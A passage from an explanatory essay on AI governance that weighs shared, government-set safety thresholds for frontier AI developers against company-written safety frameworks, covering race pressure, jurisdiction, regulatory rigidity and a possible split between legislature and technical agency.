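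Shared requirements also reduce the pressure to race. Suppose good safeguards delay a release by a month, and a company that releases a month after its rival loses $1 billion in sales to that rival. Each company then has a reason to skip the safeguards, whatever the other does. If a rule makes both wait, neither loses those sales. Several companies judge their own risk partly by comparison with competitors, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns could collectively weaken standards. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards.

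This benefit depends on who has to follow the rule. An American law would not slow a developer in China that sold only to Chinese customers, and each American company could still cite that competitor as a reason not to slow down. This problem is largely why Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

The main argument against common levels is that nobody knows enough to set them well, and a bad level would be hard to remove once it was official. If a regulator had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy, the law would have required strict safeguards at early signs of self-copying, a trigger that Anthropic dropped a year later. A regulator might have needed years to remove that trigger, while Anthropic could change its own policy in a day. The last two editions of the US government's biosafety manual, one of the models for proposed AI hazard levels, came out more than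 ten years apart.

Letting companies write their own schemes also allows some experimentation. Google DeepMind tried early alerts, and Anthropic replaced detailed controls with a requirement for strong arguments. A single government-imposed scheme would have provided less to learn from. But companies can also use this freedom to loosen a rule just before it becomes burdensome.

A rule-maker can avoid part of this trade-off by fixing only the parts of a scheme that change slowly. A limit of one extra deadly outbreak every 20 years doesn't become outdated when a better model appears, but a biology test can become useless within months. A legislature could therefore set the tolerable harm, the baseline for measuring uplift and the duty to report, and let a technical agency update the tests and safeguards without a new law. Companies could still set stricter levels.

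That arrangement needs an agency with enough experts to keep up, and the agency could come to depend on the companies for staff and data. A less demanding first step would be to require every leading developer to run the same few tests in each dangerous domain and give the results to the government, while letting each company keep its own thresholds. Officials could then use the results to compare the companies' thresholds before setting a common one.
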